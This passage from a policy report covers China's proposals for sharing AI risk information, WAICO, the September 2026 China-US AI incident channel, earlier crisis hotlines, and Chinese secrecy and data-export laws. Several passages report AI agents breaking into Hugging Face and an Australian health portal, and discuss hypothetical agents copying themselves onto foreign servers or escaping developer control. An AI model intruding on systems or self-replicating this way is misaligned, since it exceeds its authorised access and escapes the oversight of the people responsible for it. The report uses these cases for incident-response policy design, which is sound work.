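During the 2025 World AI Conference, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes held a workshop called "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI". Its participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations on several continents. Of all these meetings, it came closest to addressing what countries should tell each other when an AI system fails. The rules barred participants from revealing who said what, which lets people speak frankly but makes the workshop's results hard to judge.

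An older Track II dialogue between Americans and Chinese deals with AI and national security. R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, discussed it in an interview for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The interview covered shared worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks and the prospects for renewed talks between the governments. That September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

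In July 2024, Chinese universities, companies and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also launched their own network, the West Bund Dialogue. In its founding proposal, they promised to share knowledge of AI safety risks (共同分享、相互学习人工智能安全风险知识), which could mean either research papers or incident reports.

### Whether such statements matter

The signatories may speak only for themselves. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of AI as "fearmongering". But the Venice signatories had accepted that states might delay the training of particular models. A former vice foreign minister signed, which suggests that officials tolerate such views but not that they have adopted them.

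Signing also requires very little of the signatories. Zhipu's chief executive endorsed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and its chief scientist signed at Venice six months later, but Zhipu was still among the companies late with the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. In Shanghai, CAICT staff signed a call for mandatory safety assurance, but CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which appeared the next day, was voluntary. It added a promise to exchange experience and good practice internationally, but not to report incidents.

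Defenders of the dialogues compare them to the Pugwash conferences, where American, Soviet and other scientists began discussing nuclear arms in 1957. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in *Noema*, makes this comparison and credits Pugwash with helping to bring about arms treaties. *Noema* is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, but the precedent is real. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, and Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. But the governments could not agree on inspections, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

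Pugwash was most useful when scientists gave governments a way to check on each other, and the AI dialogues have done less of this so far. The Venice statement calls for research on verification. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which Chinese scientists contributed, has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere decide which capabilities need testing and what evidence a developer must produce before release. They would also have to work out how outsiders could check that evidence without seeing the model's weights or a company's trade secrets.

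## China's proposals for sharing AI risk information internationally

In their London statement, the scientists asked governments to exchange indicators of AI-enabled attacks. The Chinese government has been making broader proposals since 2023. Its official texts are the Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) of October 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan (人工智能全球治理行动计划) of July 2025, and the July 2026 agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is the only treaty of the three. In November 2025, experts also wrote a proposal for the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises.

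| Proposal | Force | What countries would share | With whom | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | Government declaration | Information on governing AI, in general terms | All countries | None |
| 2025 Action Plan | Non-binding conference document | Information on AI risks and threats | All countries | None specified |
| World Internet Conference report (2025) | Expert proposal | Testing tools and early warnings | All countries, through the UN | Proposed, not built |
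| WAICO agreement (2026) | Treaty, probably not yet in force | Good practice, standards and technology | Member states | A Council and a Secretariat, but no incident channel |

### The 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan

The Initiative calls on all countries to "enhance information exchange and technological cooperation" in governing AI and to prevent risks together. "Information exchange" (信息交流) could mean either sending another government a new regulation or warning it about a dangerous model. The Initiative also calls for tests based on risk levels and a rapid response to problems, but it does not make any agency responsible for them. Its most concrete proposal is for countries to discuss, within the United Nations framework, an international body to govern AI. It also objects to exclusive groups and unilateral measures that stop other countries from developing AI, so China has tied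 cooperation on risk to access to technology from the beginning.

The Action Plan builds on the Initiative, according to the American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Premier Li Qiang announced the plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The conference published the plan in its own name, so it does not bind any government, including China's.

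The plan's safety passage is more specific than the Initiative. It calls for countries to assess risks promptly, manage AI by category and level, and build a system for testing it. The English text of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) also calls on them to "promote the sharing of information as well as the development of emergency response" for AI risks and threats. This was the closest an official Chinese proposal had come to an international system for AI incidents. Two months later, TC260 addressed the international sharing of threat information in version 2.0 of its Governance Framework.

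The wording is broad enough to cover stolen model weights, a new way to remove a model's safeguards, or a model that can design a pathogen. It could also cover unlawful content. But each sentence starts with "We need to", and the passage does not specify who should send a warning, who should receive it or how quickly.

Suppose MIIT learned that a popular Chinese open model could help novices write a computer worm. Brazil would want to know, because Brazilian companies might be using the model and Brazilian networks might be targets. The plan would support warning Brazil, but it would not specify whether MIIT should send the test results or only a general caution, or whether Brazil could share what it received with the United States. MIIT would also have to decide whether to wait for the developer to publish a safer version.

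The plan also proposes open platforms for sharing good practice. This is much easier to agree on, because a company can publish its testing methods without admitting that one of its models failed.

Information about threats is a small part of the plan. ANSI's summary also lists infrastructure, sector-specific uses, data, openness, sustainability and the digital divide. A July 2026 action plan from the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments has a similar balance. Of its eight areas, the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, computing power and open-source development first. Security governance is also among the eight.

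### WAICO in late 2026

Li proposed WAICO at the same conference in July 2025. That September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the United Nations that it could complement the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. At the APEC summit a few weeks later, Xi described it as a place to cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

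Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, the organisation's seat, on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, CCTV News reported. By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At the same session it amended 15 laws, including the Emergency Response Law, but Xinhua's report does not describe the changes. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian state news outlet Vesti. No third country appears to have followed by early December, so WAICO probably does not yet exist in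 law. China's foreign ministry still spoke of setting it up and said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Yicai.

Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four purposes, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Three concern wider access to AI, a fair environment for developing it and international cooperation. The fourth is to jointly address AI's risks and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

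That fourth purpose is WAICO's safety mandate, and Article 3 gives it few tools to carry it out. WAICO is to:

- match supply and demand for AI among its members;
- cooperate on capacity building;
- coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, and share best practices;
- cooperate on research and an open-source ecosystem;
- promote global governance in line with the UN process;
- work with other international organisations.

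These functions do not include collecting incident reports, issuing warnings or coordinating emergency responses. Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which would make it hard for members to discuss an accident involving a military system.

Suppose a Chinese developer's AI agent copies itself to servers in Indonesia and Germany. China and Indonesia have signed the WAICO agreement, but it does not require China to notify Indonesia, and it does not provide either country with an emergency contact. Germany has not signed. CNCERT's existing ties with foreign response teams would be more useful in Indonesia and Germany than anything in the agreement.

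WAICO could add an incident channel without a new treaty, because its Council can create subsidiary bodies. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 countries joined and 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that the Council can also grant observer status, which might allow a Western testing institute to take part without its government joining.

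However, the Council seems designed for annual meetings. To be useful in an emergency, it would have to authorise the Secretariat in advance to receive warnings and pass them on overnight. Members would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, which China's own AI rules have not settled.

### CnAISDA and the Chinese testing institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted around the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Several countries already had national AI safety institutes by then, and foreign officials were asking which Chinese institution was the equivalent. CnAISDA is a network of institutions, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot require developers to hand over models or report incidents. It also cannot promise foreign institutes that the Chinese government will disclose anything.

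Its most visible work since Paris has been at the World AI Conference, where it convened the 2025 session on companies' safety commitments and took part again in 2026 alongside the Shanghai laboratory, Tsinghua's international governance institute, CAICT and TC260. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo suggests that foreigners may have been wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute. He sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while Beijing's institutes work out which risks to test for and how countries could cooperate.

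Some of these tools would be easy to share. The Shanghai laboratory's OpenCompass platform compares models on hundreds of benchmarks, and Tsinghua is working on international evaluation standards. If a Chinese laboratory and Britain's AI Security Institute ran the same test on the same open model and got different results, they could look for the reason without exchanging secrets. Tests for weapons knowledge would be harder to share because the questions can be dangerous.

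WAICO could displace CnAISDA as China's main body for international work on AI. It has member governments and a treaty, and Xi has promoted it in person. It seems likely to displace CnAISDA in negotiations over rules and training programmes. This is less likely in testing, because WAICO's members do not include the United States or Britain, whose institutes CnAISDA was meant to deal with. CnAISDA's own members may compete with it more strongly in testing than WAICO does. One of them, CAICT, launched an initiative under its own name at a UN-linked summit in Geneva in July 2026, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models.

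### The World Internet Conference proposal

The most detailed Chinese-hosted proposal for AI emergencies came from the World Internet Conference, which holds an annual forum and has been an international organisation headquartered in Beijing since July 2022. Its founders included CNCERT, Alibaba, Tencent and the global mobile operators' association, according to China Daily's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

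Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report, and about 40 experts from China and abroad contributed. According to Concordia AI, the report warns of AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI help with weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. It says that only a few countries now take part in cross-border tests of frontier models and calls for a wider system centred on the UN.

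Countries would first agree on which risks could threaten human survival and jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive weapons work. They would then share testing tools and platforms, which would support a cross-border warning system. If someone identified a catastrophic risk, emergency protocols could suspend dangerous experiments and halt model deployment. The report therefore goes further beyond content security than any official proposal.

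Shared tests would make the warnings more useful. If China warned Kenya that a model was "high-risk", Kenyan officials would learn little from it unless they knew what the model did and how testers measured it. With a common test, they could compare the model's results with other models', or repeat the test themselves if the weights were public.

Suspension would be much harder. Each government would have to enforce the protocol at home because the UN cannot switch off a company's servers, and in China no agency clearly has the power to stop an experiment on an unreleased model. Governments would also worry that a country whose companies were behind could call for a suspension to slow the leader down, and that the leader could dismiss a justified warning as an attempt to do this. The protocols would need to require agreed evidence, such as a test that several institutes had repeated, and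 suspensions would need to expire after a set time unless countries renewed them.

The report's official standing is modest. Concordia AI thinks the report could influence the CAC, but found that official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Ten months later, a CAC official listed "extreme loss of control" among AI's main risks, though there is no sign that the report was the reason. Some Chinese experts also consider the risk less urgent. In the same month as the report, CAICT rated loss of control from human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

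### A sincere offer or a bid for influence

Those who consider China's offer sincere can point to its consistent support for a UN role since 2023. Ma endorsed the UN's panel and dialogue, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of the WAICO agreement. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. China also works on AI risks through an existing treaty body. According to a November 2025 government white paper, it recently hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

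The emphasis on technology and training also matches what many governments want. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the first UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with no testing institute would need trained staff before it could do much with a warning about a model.

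Sceptics see WAICO as a Chinese bid for influence. Magliveras describes it as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out, and suggests that newcomers are trying to usurp a role the UN should have filled. Tanner and colleagues call it part of China's ambition to build an alternative structure. On this view, a Shanghai organisation that coordinates technical standards would help Chinese companies sell their systems to its members. It could also spread Chinese ideas about what content AI may produce, since content is still Chinese regulators' main concern.

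The proposals ask for much more sharing of capabilities than of risks. WAICO's aim of a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development supports China's case against American chip controls. The Chinese contacts Graylin spoke to in Shanghai most often asked that Washington take Chinese companies off sanctions and export-control lists. China's own commitment to sharing may have limits. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering controls on exports of its most advanced models.

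Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about China's intentions, but that WAICO's programme fits well with the UN's plans. That judgement is reasonable for training and computing power, but the sceptics have the better case on risk information, because most WAICO members do not develop frontier models. China would know far more than the others about dangerous capabilities and escaped agents, and many members will be using its open models. An incident system inside WAICO would therefore depend mainly on what China chose to disclose, and the agreement does not require it to disclose anything.

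The lack of commitment may reflect practical obstacles rather than bad faith. China has no national record of AI incidents to share and does not clearly require developers to report dangerous capabilities to the government, so officials who wanted to warn another country would have trouble finding out what to tell it. China's secrecy and data laws would also restrict what officials and companies could send abroad.

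Speakers at a Shanghai session on AI cooperation proposed a less demanding first step, in which countries would keep their own laws but agree on a common list of incident types, a reporting format and thresholds for deciding which reports are urgent. They cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid collisions while remaining enemies. Graylin supports the idea because it would let each side check the other without requiring trust. WAICO's Council could adopt such a format at its first meeting, and China could show good faith by filing the first report.

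### The American rejection of global AI governance

The United States opposes the institutions these proposals depend on. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. Ma, speaking for China at the same meeting, called for a global consensus on keeping AI under human control. At the UN dialogue in Geneva the following July, an adviser from Kratsios's office represented the United States and emphasised adoption and economic growth.

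An international warning system without the United States would miss much of the danger. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 15 percent for China. American AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health portal in 2026, and WAICO would have no right to information about either case.

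The United States objects to control by international bodies, which leaves room for sharing information in other ways. Incident sharing was one of the main AI topics at the G7 summit in June 2026. A US presidential order that month directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, through which companies can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing flaws. The United States is also building a group of partners called Pax Silica, though it deals mainly with supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories.

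Other countries can join both the Chinese and American groups. Kazakhstan did so because it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. It could in principle receive a Chinese warning and an American one about the same agent, in different formats and with different judgments of urgency. The two governments could avoid that only by talking to each other directly. In September 2026, they agreed to do so about AI incidents.

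## The China-US channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The agreement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and each government's public text covers the channel in one sentence. But it includes both of the countries that build most frontier models, unlike WAICO, which the United States has not joined. If an AI agent from one country escaped onto servers in the other, the first government would be expected to use this channel to warn the second.

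### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed separately that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

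AI came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the two sides signed nothing on it, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In early September Reuters reported that the governments were preparing talks on AI safety risks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. These would be the first formal talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term, according to a summary of the Reuters story in Huaqiao Wang's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026).

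The talks took place the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, as part of a round of trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called them the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, which explains why both governments later called the November round the "next" one. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States proposed an alert system there for AI incidents that count as national security threats.

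Trump then played down the prospects, saying on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported. The next day the summit seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement, but late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing both a regular dialogue and the incident channel.

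### The Chinese and American texts

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' English texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government expected it "in November 2026".

Shenzhen News' *中美八项成果共识，全球瞩目* (2026) reports that China and the US agreed to establish a channel for communication about AI incidents (人工智能事件的沟通渠道). The word for communication, *goutong* (沟通), is looser than *tongbao* (通报), the usual term for formally notifying someone of an incident. Neither government's text contains a duty to notify. The Chinese phrase leaves out *anquan*, the word for safety and security, so it does not limit the channel to any particular kind of incident.

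The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term, and says both leaders agreed to use it. The Chinese government's text still refers to artificial intelligence, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. By that definition, the American text might not cover any current model, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. American officials clearly mean AI in general, so the difference should not matter much in conversation. It could matter if officials had to decide quickly whether an incident involving a fairly ordinary agent was an "SI incident". The channel's operating rules will need the same definition in both languages.

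### The round due in November

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place, and neither has published a decision about how the channel will work.

Officials gave mixed signals before the dialogue's first meeting. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the "competent department" (主管部门) without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).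 A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, but the accounts of what they agreed differ:

- Xinhua's account, republished by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, has Xi calling for more communication and coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the channel.
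- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Xinhua's account leaves this out too.

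Five days later, a caption in Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. The caption accompanied Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an essay proposing that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the Shenzhen conversation as the round. Even so, a company or a response team that wanted to use the channel in early December would not have known whom to call. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

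### What a working channel needs

| Element | What officials have said | Settled in public? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" | No |
| Threshold for an alert | Bessent: "serious" incidents | No |
| Named contacts | Bessent led the American side of the talks; China has named no one | No |
| Content of an alert | Nothing | No |
| Duties after an alert | Nothing | No |

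The two governments have therefore agreed on little beyond having a channel. The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

The fullest Chinese account of what remains to be done comes from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account run by the state broadcaster. In its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in early October, people involved in the Chinese negotiations said the two sides would leave specific problems to November because time had been very short in September. The article suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a country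 fails to report. This agenda is commentary, not an official position, but it covers most of the missing elements.

The article's examples of AI incidents are models that escape or get out of control (模型失控、逃逸事件), which are very different from content security problems. The American proposal covers incidents that threaten national security. That definition is broader and could include content, since TC260's emergency guide counts some AI misinformation as a national security threat. If the channel used the American phrase without a list of examples, Beijing could report a wave of political rumours written with an American chatbot, and Washington would probably regard the report as a request for censorship. A short list of technical events would be safer. It could start with AI agents operating on outside systems without permission, theft of model weights, and AI-run attacks on critical infrastructure.

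A good threshold for notifying the other government would depend on whether the developer can still shut the AI system down, whether copies could have reached the other country, and what those copies can access. Deaths and financial losses would come too late as triggers. Under one possible two-tier rule, a government would send an alert within hours if an AI system from its territory was running without permission on the other country's networks, or if the developer could not account for every copy. It would send a less urgent notice within days if the developer had already contained the system.

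OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian health data portal in June 2026 would have qualified for an urgent alert if the portal had been Chinese. A laboratory test showing that an unreleased model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus would not qualify under either tier, because nothing has escaped. That result probably belongs in the regular dialogue. If the developer had already published the model's weights, the other country would need to know quickly, since people there might be using the model.

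The Treasury, Bessent's department, is an odd choice to run the American end of the channel, though a presidential order in June gave it a role in coordinating the repair of AI-related security flaws. China has several candidate agencies and has not chosen among them. A channel between two trade negotiators would reach people with political authority, but they would have to find someone who understood the alert. A technical duty officer in each country who is available all night and can wake a senior official would work better.

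A useful first alert could be short, stating when the incident began, what the system is doing, which addresses it is using, whether the developer can stop it, and what help the sender wants. It need not include the model's weights or explain how the system escaped. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, also thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder this.

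After an alert, the receiving government should at least confirm that it has the message, look for the system on its own networks and report what it finds. It should also agree not to treat the intrusion as a deliberate attack while investigators check. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. This is probably the most important risk the channel could reduce. If an American AI agent turned up inside a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would first suspect American hackers.

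### Earlier crisis lines

China and the United States have set up several emergency lines before, and the lines have often failed when relations were at their worst.

The two presidents have had a direct telephone line since 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, killing three people. Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call for about a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan island with 24 people on board. American officials tried for hours to reach senior Chinese counterparts and got no answer.

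The defence ministries added their own line in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese ministry refused, and later said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had already cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

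The telephones worked in all these cases, but Chinese officials either lacked permission to speak before the leadership had decided on a position or refused a call in order to show displeasure. An AI channel would face the same problem if every alert needed political approval. Negotiators could reduce this problem by letting duty officers confirm an alert and exchange technical facts without speaking for their governments. Frequent tests would also help. Washington and Moscow tested their 1963 hotline every hour, so operators on each side knew someone was at the other end.

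An AI channel could also fail because neither government knows about an incident, which was mostly not a problem for the older lines. Both governments knew at once about the embassy bombing, the collision and the balloon, but a company may be the first to know about an escaped agent and may have good reasons to keep quiet. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules, which China has not finished writing.

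The link to trade talks makes the channel easier to use but also more fragile. Bessent and his Chinese counterparts meet often, unlike the scientists and diplomats in Geneva. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If Beijing responded to a later restriction by suspending trade talks, the AI dialogue could stop too. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. A separate military line would be useful in an AI incident involving weapons, though China has cut off military contacts more readily than most other contacts.

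### Sceptics and supporters

American sceptics argue that Beijing used the Geneva meeting to learn what Washington knew and planned while offering little in return, and that it sent officials who could not discuss how to test a model. The complaint about expertise is partly fair. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation, and although the CAC, MIIT and the science ministry also sent people, regulators cannot replace engineers who examine models. The complaint about information is hard to assess, since the governments met in private and learning about the other side is a normal purpose of talks.

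Other American officials worry less about spying than about where talks could lead. After the September agreement, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent himself has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials may be equally suspicious of an American alert about a Chinese model. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes two countries that each see the other as the problem.

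Supporters reply that emergency lines are meant for rivals. Washington and Moscow opened theirs less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, even though they didn't trust each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis starts. Bessent has similarly defended the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

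The supporters have the better argument about alerts. A warning that an agent has escaped reveals much less than a discussion of testing methods, and it gives the country that sends it protection from being blamed for an attack. The sceptics' case is stronger for the wider dialogue, because sharing methods for testing dangerous capabilities could teach a rival how to build them. The governments could set up alerts first, separately from that dialogue. Each could name a duty officer and a technical institute, and the two sides could then rehearse their response to a fictional escape. A drill would show within a day whether anyone answers, without requiring either side to reveal a real secret.

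## State secrets and data export law

A real alert, unlike a drill with invented facts, might contain information that Chinese law keeps inside the country. Secrecy, data and counter-espionage laws already limit what companies, laboratories and officials may tell foreigners, and in October 2026 the government proposed export controls on AI as well. None of these rules bans AI risk warnings as such, but several depend on broad terms such as "national security and interests", and the engineer or official who wants to send a warning usually has no say over what they cover.

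| Rule | Test | Who decides | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, Article 13 | Disclosure could harm national security or interests | Agencies with classification powers; secrecy authorities in disputes | For supplying secrets abroad, normally 5 to 10 years in prison |
| State Secrets Law, Article 64 (work secrets) | Not a state secret, but a leak would have "certain adverse effects" | The agency that holds the information | For officials, discipline up to dismissal |
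| Data Security Law, Article 31 | "Important data" leaves China | Regulators identify the data; the CAC assesses the export | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; up to 10 million in serious cases |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Data stored in China goes to a foreign court or enforcement body | The "competent authority" | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; up to 5 million for serious consequences |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4 | Unlawful supply to foreigners of material related to national security | State security agencies | Up to 15 days' detention and, normally, fines of up to 50,000 yuan for individuals or 500,000 for organisations, if the act is not a crime |

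### State secrets and work secrets

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law (保守国家秘密法) in February 2024, effective 1 May. The law covers fields including defence, diplomacy, the economy, science and technology, and criminal investigations. For information to become a state secret, someone with classification powers has to designate it and assign it one of three levels. Private companies generally have no such powers, so an alarming test result at DeepSeek would not automatically become a state secret. It could become one if the company ran the test under a classified government contract, or if an agency classified the finding after receiving it.

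Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, judges can convict a person for unlawfully supplying material abroad even if it had no secrecy marking, provided the person knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security and interests. Article 111 of the Criminal Law covers "intelligence" (情报) as well as state secrets, and the court defined intelligence to include non-public matters of this kind. Especially serious cases carry sentences of ten years to life, and the Criminal Law allows the death penalty for the most serious.

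The category of work secrets (工作秘密) is new to the statute and has a much lower threshold. It covers information that an agency produces or obtains in its work and that would have "certain adverse effects" (一定不利影响) if leaked, which could include embarrassment. The law leaves the details to separate measures. If a developer told MIIT that its new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, the ministry's file on the model would probably be a work secret. Article 64 does not clearly cover the developer's own copy of the results, but few companies would send a foreign institute material the ministry was treating as internal.

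### Important data and requests from abroad

The Data Security Law (数据安全法) of 2021 restricts exports of important data. The CAC's 2022 measures on data exports define this as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety if someone altered, leaked or misused it. A company that wants to send such data abroad applies to the national CAC for an assessment through its provincial CAC office. The assessment can take 45 working days after the CAC accepts the application, and longer in complicated cases.

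Taken literally, the definition of important data would cover evidence that a model can design a pathogen. The CAC's March 2024 provisions on cross-border data flows narrow it in practice, because a company need not treat data as important when exporting it unless a regulator has notified the company or published a list that includes the data. The provisions also exempt data from academic cooperation that contains no personal information or important data. No published list appears to name AI test results, so a university could probably send them to a foreign colleague today without an assessment, though a regulator could change that by adding them to its list.

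The 2024 provisions exempt emergencies in which someone must send data abroad to protect life, health or property, but the exemption applies only to personal information. A Chinese hospital could therefore send a patient's records to a specialist in Singapore at once. A power company trying to stop an AI agent would have no equivalent exemption for important data that could help a foreign utility stop the same agent.

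Article 36 applies to all data stored in China, however harmless. Nobody in China may give such data to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities, who handle requests under treaties or on the basis of reciprocity. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American bank, the company could send its logs to the bank, provided they contained no restricted data, but would need permission to send them to the FBI. The article probably doesn't cover Britain's AI Security Institute, which does research and has no enforcement role. The European Commission is a harder case because it now enforces the EU's AI rules, and the Chinese term for law enforcement (执法) also covers enforcement by regulators.

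### The Counter-Espionage Law

The revised Counter-Espionage Law (反间谍法) took effect on 1 July 2023. The earlier version already defined espionage to include supplying state secrets and intelligence to foreign organisations. The revision extended this to "other documents, data, materials or items related to national security and interests" (其他关系国家安全和利益的文件、数据、资料、物品). The foreign recipient does not have to be a spy agency.

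The law still applies only if someone supplies the material unlawfully, so an approved exchange or an ordinary publication should be safe. But it is hard to know in advance what officials will regard as related to national security. Under Article 38, secrecy authorities determine in criminal cases whether something is a state secret or intelligence. The article does not mention the new category of other documents and data, so state security agencies initially decide what falls into it.

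Enforcement of these laws has made Chinese experts cautious about foreign contacts. In May 2023 state media reported raids on Capvision, a consultancy that connected clients with paid experts, and accused foreign organisations of using such firms to obtain sensitive information. A scientist might well refuse to tell a foreign safety institute about an unreleased Chinese model, even if the law allowed it.

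### The export controls proposed in October 2026

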